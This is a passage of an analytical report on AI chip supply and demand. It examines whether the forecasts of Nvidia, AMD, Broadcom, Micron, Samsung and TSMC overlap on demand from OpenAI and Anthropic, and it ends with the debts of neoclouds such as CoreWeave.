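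Revenue is also a poor guide to how many chips buyers need to house. In August, Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt at about $25 billion for Blackwell, its previous generation of AI chips, and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which began shipping that month. If Nvidia sold only Blackwell this year and only Vera Rubin next year, it could increase revenue by 75% with just 9% more gigawatts. The true increase in gigawatts must be larger, because Vera Rubin already brought in nearly $20 billion last quarter and some Blackwell sales will continue. Nvidia gave no shipment count for Vera Rubin (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so outsiders can't calculate the exact increase. Still, the data-centre shortage that Altman mentioned may be less of an obstacle to Nvidia's forecast than the 75% figure suggests. Finding the money may be a greater obstacle,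 because each gigawatt costs so much more.

### How much depends on the AI labs

Altman told Samsung that only OpenAI and Anthropic really drive the large increases in demand. Nvidia's forecasts allow a rough check of that claim. On the November call, Kress said she expected the main frontier labs, which train the most advanced models, to provide about 15% of data centre revenue this fiscal year. In August, she had expected the labs that Nvidia supports financially to make up roughly a quarter of its total business next year.

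Suppose these are roughly the same labs. Of every $100 of Nvidia's revenue this year, about $14 comes from them. If revenue grows by 75%, the $100 becomes $175, and the labs' quarter of that is about $44. They would account for $30 of the $75 increase, or 40%. That is a lot for a handful of companies, but well short of Altman's claim.

The labs' real share could be higher. Hyperscalers bought $60 billion of Nvidia's data centre products last quarter and use some of them to run models for OpenAI and Anthropic. It isn't clear whether Kress's 15% includes those chips. If it doesn't, Altman may be closer to the truth than the calculation suggests. Nvidia also has an interest in appearing less dependent on a few customers. Yet in its August results, Huang said that a single lab had been driving data centre construction a year earlier and that several were now expanding at once, which implies that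 much of the growth came from AI labs.

Kress also pointed to the cloud companies' backlog of signed but unfulfilled contracts, which had reached $2.5 trillion, up from $2 trillion three months earlier. This is good evidence that cloud companies expect to need more chips. But the backlog includes large contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding it to the labs' own agreements with Nvidia counts some of the same computing twice.

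### The other suppliers

AMD's Lisa Su, quoted by Duprey, also says that demand is higher than supply, and AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027. The first customers to run work on Helios, AMD's new rack of AI chips, are Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Nvidia sells to the same companies. Blackwood lists Microsoft and Oracle among those already running Vera Rubin racks, and 刘 reports that OpenAI and Meta have adopted the Vera processor.

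Nvidia and AMD could both meet their forecasts if the market grew fast enough. In August, Kress said that the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending was expected to rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 63%. Huang said that Nvidia's other customers, who make up about half its business, were increasing their purchases by 100% a year. If both rates held and chips kept the same share of spending, Nvidia's market would grow by about 81%. That would be enough for both companies, but it would leave little room for the chips that Google, Amazon and OpenAI design for themselves to gain market share. If those three also plan to grow faster than the market, the five companies cannot all meet their plans.

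Broadcom is the most relevant supplier because it helps Google and OpenAI develop their chips. In December 2025 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that Broadcom had AI orders of at least $73 billion to deliver over the next 18 months. Anthropic alone had ordered $21 billion of systems built around Google's TPUs. These figures are a year old and predate Jalapeño, but they show how much of a supplier's order book can depend on one AI company.

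Memory makers have sold much of their output in advance. Samsung and SK hynix told investors in October 2025 that customers had already reserved the HBM the companies planned to make in 2026. Customers have also committed to more than 75% of Micron's shipments in fiscal 2027, which ends around the beginning of September. Micron's management said it had no "line of sight to when supply and demand balance". Duprey reports that Micron's revenue rose by 379% in its latest quarter. A memory maker can't increase its output nearly fivefold in a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices.

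Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, said 2027 was "basically booked out" and that customers were already booking 2028. The company also has an agreement worth about $20 billion with one major AI company, which Duprey doesn't name.

| Supplier | What it expects or has sold | Period | Dependence on the same few buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue of about $130 billion | Quarter to January 2027 | Main frontier labs about 15% of data centre revenue this fiscal year |
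| Nvidia | Revenue growth of about 75% | Fiscal 2028, roughly calendar 2027 | Labs it supports financially about a quarter of business, as estimated in August |
| AMD | Revenue growth above 80% | 2027 | No share given; first Helios users include OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Broadcom | AI orders of at least $73 billion | 18 months from December 2025 | Anthropic had ordered $21 billion |
| Micron | More than 75% of shipments committed | Fiscal 2027 | No share given |
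| Coherent | "Basically booked out" | 2027 | About $20 billion agreed with one unnamed AI company |

The rows of this table can't be added together, because the price of an Nvidia system may already include Micron's memory and Coherent's parts. The figures also measure different things, since Nvidia and AMD have published nonbinding forecasts, while Micron and Coherent are describing bookings.

### Nvidia's supply commitments

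Nvidia's supply commitments, the amount it has promised to pay suppliers for future parts and manufacturing capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. According to 박, Nvidia attributed the increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. The total also covers other parts and factory capacity, so the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix won't receive all of the extra $111 billion.

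Nvidia spent about $29 billion making its products last quarter. At that rate, the $390 billion commitment would cover more than three years of these costs. If revenue grows by 75% and margins match Nvidia's forecast, the costs will rise to at least $190 billion a year, and the commitment will cover about two years. The comparison is rough because some of the commitment pays for capacity rather than parts, and some of Nvidia's costs fall outside it.

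Nvidia would be unwise to promise so much if it doubted its own forecast, and it knows more about its customers' plans than any outsider. Kress made a similar argument in August, when she said the supply Nvidia had already lined up gave her confidence in its growth. This is a good reason to believe Nvidia will have enough parts, but it is weaker evidence that customers will want the finished chips, because customers aren't party to Nvidia's contracts with its suppliers.

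A larger commitment is stronger evidence of Nvidia's confidence, but it also increases how much Nvidia could lose if it is wrong. If its sales stopped growing, Nvidia would have agreed to buy more than three years' worth of parts, many of them on a schedule designed for much faster growth. It could ask suppliers to delay deliveries or try to sell the parts to someone else. But Nvidia introduces new products every year, with Vera Rubin Ultra due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, and parts made for one generation may not suit the next.

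Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports Kress as saying that the supply agreements extend to the end of the decade. On the day of its results, Nvidia also announced deals to expand its suppliers' factories. Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the small boards on which chips are mounted, plans to reserve more than 3.5 times as much capacity for Nvidia as it does now. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the added capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028.

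Nvidia is paying for part of this expansion. According to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), it has agreements worth nearly $3 billion, including advance payments, with Amkor, which packages processors and memory together. It is also putting several billion dollars into new packaging lines at SPIL in Taiwan, which will add to the capacity reserved for Nvidia by mid-2029. These suppliers are safer than they would be with only a forecast, because Nvidia has taken on some of the risk.

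Reserved capacity could make overlapping plans harder to correct. If a buyer switches from Nvidia to AMD, a factory that serves both can switch too. But a production line reserved for Nvidia may stand idle while AMD's suppliers build another, even though the buyer needs only one set of chips. The owner could probably offer the line to AMD, but would have to renegotiate with Nvidia and perhaps change the equipment.

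One sign of restraint is that Nvidia and its partners announced plans in October to increase substrate capacity to 2.5 times its current level over three years. That is about 36% a year, whereas growth of 75% a year would require more than five times the current capacity over the same period. Nvidia may be assuming that growth will slow, or its partners may be unable to build faster. Nvidia also earns more from each gigawatt with every new generation, so the number of substrates doesn't need to grow as fast as its revenue.

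In August, Kress said that Nvidia's average wait for payment had risen to 60 days because it had given financially strong customers longer to pay for some large purchases. Such terms are normal for good customers, but they mean that Nvidia is paying some suppliers early while waiting longer for some of its own income. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's commitments total $540 billion once its promises to customers are included.

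### Samsung's answer

Kim Yong-kwan, the president in charge of management strategy at Samsung's chip division, gave the fullest public reply to fears of a glut. He spoke to investors in Singapore on 18 November, two days after Altman's interview, at a forum Samsung held alongside a Morgan Stanley conference. Altman had made his case to Samsung's presidents less than three weeks earlier, but Kim doesn't mention him in the remarks that 박 reports, citing Reuters.

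Kim argued that spending on AI reflects a structural change rather than another cyclical upswing. In the past, he said, chipmakers rushed to invest because they expected demand to grow, and ended up with too much supply. Now they sign long-term agreements with their customers, so both sides can see how much the customers need and how much the chipmakers will produce. He concluded that today's investment is based on demand that companies can confirm rather than on speculation. He also thought that the neoclouds' debts posed little threat to AI as a whole, since neoclouds made up only about 8% of the market.

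Kim's argument is strongest against the simplest version of the double-counting claim, in which a memory maker builds a factory because several customers have mentioned large numbers. If those customers have signed contracts, Samsung has better evidence of demand than what they say in conversation. Samsung may also supply several competing chip designers, which would let it see how much memory each of them wants and give it a better view of the industry's combined plans than any one designer has.

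Most of the contracts that concern AI chips are with companies in the middle of the supply chain, such as Nvidia and AMD. Each may reserve memory from Samsung in the hope of supplying the same OpenAI data centre. Samsung would then have two real agreements, though only one of the two customers will make the sale to OpenAI. Samsung can see from its long-term agreements what chip designers have ordered, but not whether they are counting on the same sale.

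Also, each of the three large memory makers sees only its own contracts. If a designer placed duplicate orders with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, all three order books would look healthy. Samsung might suspect that the total was too high, especially after hearing Altman's warning, but it would need its rivals' figures to be sure.

Kim was speaking to current and potential Samsung shareholders, so he had reason to sound calm. He may still be right, because Samsung will lose a great deal of money if it builds factories for customers who don't appear, and it has been through enough downturns to know that. But in the reported remarks he gave no figures for the share of Samsung's output under contract, or for the length and terms of those contracts. Without those figures, investors can't tell how much protection the agreements provide.

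### What long-term agreements bind buyers to

박 describes long-term memory agreements as a way to fix volumes and suppliers in advance. They don't necessarily fix the price. Nvidia has been signing multi-year memory contracts while warning that rising memory prices will reduce its profits, so it evidently hasn't locked in the old price for all the memory it needs. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, should fall from about 75% last quarter to between 71% and 72% this quarter.

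If prices can rise under these agreements, they can presumably also fall. A customer could then buy every chip it promised to buy and still leave the memory maker with far less revenue than it expected when it approved the factory. Kim's agreements might protect Samsung from cancelled orders but not from a glut, because a glut also depends on whether the price covers the cost of production.

Nvidia's own orders are firmer on price. 박 explains that Nvidia can't easily pass on higher costs to customers who have already agreed a price and has to wait for new orders, which suggests that the existing orders are proper contracts. In August, Kress said that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins early in 2027. Customers who knew this had a reason to order before then. In a shortage they may not have received many extra chips, but their early orders could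 have made the queue look longer.

The penalty for cancelling matters more than the length of the contract. Suppose an AI chip designer agrees to buy $10 billion of memory and pays 10% in advance, but demand weakens and it needs only $6 billion. If it takes the other $4 billion and resells it at half price, it loses $2 billion. If the contract lets it cancel the unwanted part and give up only the deposit on that part, it loses $400 million, so it will cancel. To make cancelling as expensive as taking delivery, the deposit would have to be 50%, or the contract would have to require payment whether or not the customer took the memory.

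A deposit therefore protects the supplier less in a serious glut than in a mild one. If the designer could resell the memory at only 5% below the contract price, it would take delivery and lose $200 million rather than cancel. Kim hasn't said what Samsung's customers would have to pay to cancel, and Micron's figure of 75% doesn't show how hard it would be for its customers to withdraw.

Reputation gives buyers another reason to honor their contracts. Nvidia relies on three large memory makers and needs all of them for future products, so breaking a contract might put it last in line for chips in the next shortage. Samsung, in turn, may be reluctant to sue one of its few very large customers when it could agree to deliver the chips a year later. That would preserve the relationship and the contract, but Samsung would have a factory without enough work in the meantime. Some agreements of this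 kind did not survive earlier downturns.

Suppliers get more reassurance from customers' payments toward new factories than from agreements on volume alone. Once Nvidia has paid for part of a packaging line, it can't recover the money by changing its forecast, and the supplier has less of its own money at risk. Because these contracts make it expensive to reserve capacity just in case, they may also discourage overlapping plans, though they can't prevent them.

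### How TSMC checks the forecasts

TSMC makes chips for competing designers, so it is well placed to notice when their plans overlap. In January 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that he was nervous about the scale of its investment, then planned at $52 billion to $56 billion for the year, and that careless spending would be a disaster for TSMC. He had therefore spent months asking his customers and their customers, the large cloud companies, whether AI was helping their businesses and whether they could afford their plans.

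Asking cloud companies is a sensible way for TSMC to check a chip designer's forecast. The designer may promise to sell every chip, but its cloud customers know how many they intend to install. If Nvidia and AMD both expect to fill the same data center, the cloud company can tell TSMC that their forecasts count the same demand twice.

The check has limits because the cloud companies' plans depend partly on OpenAI and Anthropic, and two cloud companies may both hope to serve the same lab. The cloud companies also compete with one another for scarce chips, which gives them a reason to tell TSMC that they need plenty. Wei found their finances reassuring, but being able to pay for the chips wouldn't stop them from ordering too many.

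TSMC can build less than its customers ask for, and Altman's call in 2025 for it to expand suggests that at least one large buyer thought it was being too cautious. Nvidia's latest announcement describes a closer relationship. In it, Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said that working with Nvidia helps the foundry plan for future technology and prepare its factories. These discussions help TSMC avoid building too little, but they could lead it to build too much if Nvidia's rivals are equally persuasive.

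## What the buyers have committed to and can use

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom plan to supply OpenAI with about 28 gigawatts of AI chips by the end of the decade. OpenAI ran 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and wants 30 by 2030, so the suppliers' plans roughly match what it says it needs. The risk of a glut comes more from timing and money, because OpenAI won't have room for most of these chips until close to 2030 and its revenue stopped growing in the autumn of 2026.

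### The chips promised to OpenAI

OpenAI announced three large chip deals in the autumn of 2025, totaling at least 26 gigawatts. In September, NVIDIA (2025) published a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI, and said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in the company as those systems went into use. In October, AMD agreed to supply 6 gigawatts. A week later, Broadcom signed a term sheet (a contract outline) for 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI.

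Nvidia's August 2026 blog post *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* puts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts through 2030, up from Nvidia's earlier figure. They could reach about 16 if Nvidia extends an arrangement at a site in Ohio. The 12 gigawatts presumably include whatever remains of the 2025 letter of intent, so adding the two figures would count many of the same chips twice.

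| Supplier | Gigawatts, autumn 2025 | Gigawatts, late 2026 | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 10 | About 12, or 16 with the Ohio extension | A mix of existing and planned commitments; the extension is Nvidia's option |
| AMD | 6 | 6 | An agreement, with AMD shares for OpenAI at milestones |
| Broadcom (OpenAI's own chips) | 10 | 10 | A term sheet in 2025; first chips due by the end of 2026 |
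| Total | 26 | 28, or 32 with the extension | |

The table carries the 2025 totals forward for AMD and Broadcom. It omits Cerebras, a much smaller supplier, and 2 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI contracted from Amazon in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. If Amazon supplies that capacity with its own Trainium chips, the total rises to 30 gigawatts, or 34 with the Ohio extension.

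Nvidia doesn't say how much of its 12 gigawatts already exists and how much is planned. It values the opportunity at roughly $600 billion. At $40 billion a gigawatt, Kress's figure for Vera Rubin, 12 gigawatts would bring in $480 billion and 16 would bring in $640 billion. So the $600 billion probably includes much of the optional part, unless Nvidia expects later generations to cost much more.

AMD's deal gives OpenAI an unusual reason to take the chips. OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages, as it installs AMD's systems and meets other conditions. It might therefore buy AMD chips it doesn't need, and buy fewer chips from other suppliers.

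Broadcom's 10 gigawatts are the least certain. *OpenAI-Broadcom AI chips, Qualcomm-Modular deal, SK Hynix listing* (Nusca, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Broadcom designed the Jalapeño chip in nine months and that TSMC manufactures it. Hock Tan says it matches Nvidia's Blackwell and Google's TPUs for speed and efficiency with language models, but he has a commercial interest in saying so. To meet the term sheet's target of 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029, OpenAI would have to install more than five times its entire 2025 capacity in newly designed chips within about three years.

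OpenAI has good reason to arrange for more chips than it needs when one of its suppliers might be late, but doing so makes the suppliers' forecasts overlap. OpenAI can ask Nvidia and AMD for more chips if Jalapeño disappoints, and it needs fewer of theirs if Jalapeño works well.

### One gigawatt in several announcements

OpenAI's cloud contracts mostly concern the same chips. Its largest contract with Oracle covers 4.5 gigawatts, for which OpenAI will reportedly pay $30 billion a year, according to the education company DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) confirms that Oracle's cloud runs Nvidia systems at OpenAI's main site in Abilene, Texas. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, describes the same arrangement at a site still under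 construction, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

A gigawatt at such a site can therefore be counted in both Nvidia's total and Oracle's backlog. The Oracle contract is fairly solid evidence that the site will open, since Oracle said in November that it had raised all the money it needs for the work, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

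The Ohio site's capacity could also be double-counted. OpenAI could eventually use about 8 gigawatts there, but the first 4.25 are part of Nvidia's 12 gigawatts, and the other 3.75 are the optional part of Nvidia's 16.

AMD's chips can also reach OpenAI through an intermediary. On the day of Altman's Semafor interview, the neocloud TensorWave announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). These chips may well count towards AMD's 6 gigawatts. Adding TensorWave's capacity, Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts and Ohio's 8 to the suppliers' 28 could therefore count some chips twice, and would raise the total to 41 gigawatts, almost 50% more.

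The demand figure for memory is also inflated. OpenAI's preliminary Stargate agreements with Samsung and SK projected demand equal to 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, but this was a production target, not a binding order (Jie, 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*). SK hynix's head of HBM sales, Kim Ki-tae, said that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Some of those requests could be for the same data centres, but Kim didn't break them down.

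### Room for the chips

OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, according to an investor memo described in taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In April 2026 the company told investors it had identified over 8 gigawatts and was planning for 30 by 2030. A source told taekim that OpenAI could see where another 14 might come from, which left about 8 gigawatts of the target with no likely source.

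By the end of April, OpenAI said it had secured more than 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, over 3 of them in the previous 90 days. OpenAI has arranged to get this capacity, but much of it may not have been built. The company has since added the Ohio lease and a planned 3.2-gigawatt site called Camellia, which the technology site iXBT reported. If April's total included neither, OpenAI had arranged or planned about 21 gigawatts by August, including the optional part of the Ohio lease.

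The Ohio project's headline capacity is a poor guide to what will be built in the next few years. In June, *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) gave the project's size as 10 gigawatts. The August agreement was for up to roughly 8 gigawatts, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project*, 2026). The site may therefore add little to the demand a chip supplier should plan for in 2027.

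The 82 largest AI data centres that Epoch AI was tracking in August had a combined power of about 12.7 gigawatts, according to ifeng's *冷战核废墟变8吉瓦AI超级工厂！黄仁勋押15亿，OpenAI独霸20年* (2026). The chips promised to OpenAI alone would use more than twice as much power.

OpenAI could still find the space by 2030. To get from 1.9 gigawatts to 30 in five years, it has to grow by about 74% a year, much slower than tripling each year. The table shows the result of growing steadily at that rate.

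| End of year | Gigawatts running | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 | |
| 2026 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 2027 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 2028 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| 2029 | 17.3 | 7.3 |
| 2030 | 30.0 | 12.7 |

On this path, OpenAI needs almost as many new chips in 2030 as in the previous four years combined. If the suppliers instead spread their 28 gigawatts evenly over the five years, they would deliver nearly 17 by the end of 2028, when OpenAI would have room for about 8. About half the chips delivered by then would be too early, even though the five-year totals match. Actual deliveries will also start slowly, so the gap should be smaller, but foundries and memory makers have to build their factories well before OpenAI finishes its buildings.

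Some of those data centres won't be built. The Decoder reports that an expansion at the Texas site was rejected, and that OpenAI paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped a Norwegian one. In November 2026, OpenAI discussed revising the capacity it expects in 2027 after candidates who favour restricting data centres won American elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, cites a March Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area.

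A shortfall would affect some suppliers more than others. Nvidia is supporting the Ohio site on the condition that only its systems go into it, so OpenAI can't use Jalapeño or AMD chips there. If OpenAI reached only 20 gigawatts by 2030 and Nvidia provided 12 of them, AMD and Broadcom would be left with 8, half of what they have been promised. Nvidia could then be right about its own sales even if its rivals' suppliers had too much capacity.

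Any comparison between chips and buildings is approximate, for two reasons. Nvidia measures the first phase in Ohio in "IT-GW", which counts power for computing equipment but not cooling or other losses. If all 28 gigawatts were measured this way, and cooling and other losses added a fifth, OpenAI would need about 34 gigawatts of power. OpenAI can also replace old chips with new ones in the same building, so chip sales can exceed the added building space without any chips going to waste. Nvidia expects several such upgrades in Ohio over 20 years, each worth $150 billion to $200 billion to the company.

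### Whether OpenAI can pay for them

Until recently, OpenAI's revenue grew almost exactly in proportion to its computing capacity. Its annualised revenue, which extends recent sales to a full year, was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. At the same ratio, 30 gigawatts would require annualised revenue of about $300 billion.

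OpenAI's revenue stood at roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its internal expectations. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. In October, OpenAI still expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to 虎嗅网.

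OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about 57% a year to get from $50 billion to $300 billion in four years. This is far below its growth in 2024 and 2025, so two flat months don't put it out of reach. Sales also move with each new model. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports growth of 50% between the second and third quarters. Customers liked GPT-6, which came out in September, but were much less impressed by GPT-6.2 in November. OpenAI won't explain how it calculates annualised revenue, so small changes in it are hard to interpret.

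If OpenAI rented all 30 gigawatts at the rate it reportedly pays Oracle, it would owe $200 billion a year, four times its present revenue. Using its own chips should lower that cost. But Altman's plan to sell tokens at a thin margin would also reduce the income from each gigawatt, so the ratio of $10 billion per gigawatt may not last.

OpenAI is unlikely to run out of money soon. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, and a source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Suppliers are more likely to be hurt by a slower build-out. In January, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company commits capital "in tranches" as demand grows. If it keeps to that policy, a few more flat months should lead it to postpone some of the later purchases that suppliers' forecasts depend on.

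This wouldn't necessarily reduce the world's need for chips. Forlini notes that Google's latest model is taking market share and that Anthropic has done well with business customers. When a company switches from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, the work still needs chips, though they are probably Google's TPUs. Suppliers that depend on OpenAI would lose a sale that Google's chip partner, Broadcom, might gain.

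### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's plans are easier to check than OpenAI's because it had to publish them before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

Anthropic's filing lists $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments for computing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the commitments, almost a quarter, depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. The payments run until 2045, and most of the longer-term ones fall after 2030.

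Only $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments is due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). This figure is more useful than the total for assessing the risk of a chip glut in the next year or two. At its third-quarter rate of $17 billion, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due. If revenue grew by just 10% a quarter, it would total about $87 billion over those 12 months, enough to cover the payments but not much else. Anthropic also raised $81 billion in its share sale.

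Anthropic's actual revenue growth was 47% in the third quarter, down from about 144% in the second, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Revenue would still more than quadruple in a year at the lower rate, so the slowdown does not in itself indicate trouble. But a supplier that had planned on the second quarter's rate would by now have far too many chips.

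OpenAI estimated in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI was telling its investors how far ahead it was, so these estimates may be low. At the reported Oracle rate, $69.8 billion would rent more than 10 gigawatts for a year. Anthropic may be paying more per gigawatt than OpenAI, paying in advance for later years, or expanding faster than OpenAI thought.

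Anthropic has made firmer commitments than OpenAI, at least on paper. That reduces the risk for its suppliers but doesn't determine which of them will benefit. A cloud company that offers both its own chips and Nvidia's can often fulfill a computing contract with either, so two chip designers may be counting on the same contract.

### Do two companies drive the growth?

Nvidia's sales figures don't show whether only OpenAI and Anthropic are driving the large increases in demand, because the $60 billion that hyperscalers spent with Nvidia last quarter includes chips for the two labs.

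Capital spending allows a better test. Kress's figures for the five largest hyperscalers imply that their capital spending will rise by about $500 billion in 2027. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. We can use these figures to estimate how much of the increase the two labs could account for if hyperscalers paid for all of the labs' new capacity. This assumption overstates the labs' share, because Oracle, SoftBank and the neoclouds pay for some of that capacity.

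On the steady path in the table above, OpenAI adds 1.4 gigawatts in 2026 and 2.4 in 2027. Based on the middle of OpenAI's estimates for Anthropic, Anthropic adds about 2 gigawatts in 2026 and 4 in 2027. The two labs' new capacity would cost around $165 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. That rise of roughly $135 billion is equal to 27% of the hyperscalers' increase.

If OpenAI keeps tripling its capacity, it would add 3.8 gigawatts in 2026 and 11.4 in 2027, and the two labs would account for about 90% of the increase, close to what Altman said. But OpenAI would then be running 17 gigawatts by the end of 2027, more than Epoch AI's 82 largest sites combined, and the Ohio site would barely have opened. So the true share is probably much nearer to 27% than 90%.

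Long-term contracts are stronger evidence for Altman's warning. OpenAI's commitments of $1.4 trillion and Anthropic's of $895 billion come to about $2.3 trillion, nearly as much as the cloud companies' $2.5 trillion backlog. That total and the backlog overlap only in part, because OpenAI's figure is a year old and includes chip deals, and some of Anthropic's commitments are to companies outside the backlog. Even so, the backlog probably could not have grown so large without these two customers. Altman may have been thinking of such contracts when he spoke to the Samsung presidents.

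Hyperscalers also need chips for search, advertising and their own models. This internal use requires no contract, so it never appears in a backlog. Nvidia says cloud companies and large enterprises, which can finance their own sites, will remain most of its business. Altman's "only two" is too strong for chip purchases as a whole, but it fairly describes the largest commitments, which are also the most exposed to a change of plan.

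### Cheaper AI and the need for chips

AI companies can do the same work with fewer chips every year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If people kept using AI for the same tasks, and the whole saving came from using less processor time, the number of chips needed would fall by about 92% in a year.

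People don't go on using it for the same tasks, because lower prices attract more use. Economists measure this response by its elasticity, e, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If cost falls 13-fold and e stays constant, the need for chips changes by a factor of

13^(e − 1)

At e = 1, use also rises 13-fold and the need for chips stays the same. At e = 1.2, use rises about 22-fold and the need for chips grows by 67%. At e = 0.8, use still rises almost eightfold, but the need for chips falls by 40%. A forecast of chip sales depends heavily on the elasticity of demand for AI, which nobody knows well enough to tell which of these cases applies.

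The record so far suggests a value above 1. OpenAI's capacity grew almost tenfold between 2023 and 2025 while AI rapidly became cheaper, though much of that growth came from new abilities and new customers rather than from lower prices. Better models also lead people to try harder tasks. A programmer who once asked for a single function may now leave an agent working on a whole project overnight, which uses far more computing than one would expect from the price of a benchmark question.

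Altman relied on the same argument in Yongin. 임 and 김 report that he told the Samsung presidents the market for tokens is so large that the rules of a commodity business don't apply. To illustrate, he cited the heaviest user, whose consumption rose roughly tenfold a year, but this example doesn't measure demand. If the cost of that user's work had fallen 13-fold a year, the user would have needed slightly fewer chips each year despite the tenfold growth.

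OpenAI's flat revenue also doesn't show whether it needed more processors. If its prices fell during those two months, customers may have used more tokens for the same money, and its need for processors would depend on how much less computing each token took. Chip suppliers would learn more from how busy OpenAI's existing processors are, but OpenAI doesn't publish that.

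## Debt, guarantees and the neoclouds

Neoclouds buy most of their AI chips with borrowed money, so their orders depend on lenders as well as customers. CoreWeave, the best known of them, plans to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 on revenue of about $13 billion. CoreWeave would have to cut its orders if investors and lenders stopped covering the difference, even if its customers still wanted every chip.

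### What the neoclouds owe

CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $110 million a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Its revenue grew by 168% to $3.66 billion, and it made an operating profit of $207 million, but its interest expense was $846 million, more than four times that profit.

CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, up from $35.6 billion three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Bonds it sold in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by the middle of October. A six-year bond paying 9.675% has to fall to about 80 cents on the dollar to yield that much. CoreWeave still pays the same interest on its existing bonds, but buyers of new ones would want a yield close to 15%.

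Other companies with low credit ratings were paying far less than CoreWeave. Their average yield was 8.41%, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Most of the problem was therefore specific to CoreWeave, although *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) describes the company as an early warning sign for AI investments generally.

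CoreWeave's bonds and shares slumped despite a growing backlog of signed contracts. The backlog rose from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September, and in August the company told investors about roughly $25 billion of new commitments, as Fortune reported. The bonds and shares kept falling in October even after chief executive Michael Intrator pointed to the backlog, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). Creditors may have doubted that the customers would pay, or that CoreWeave could afford the chips needed to serve them.

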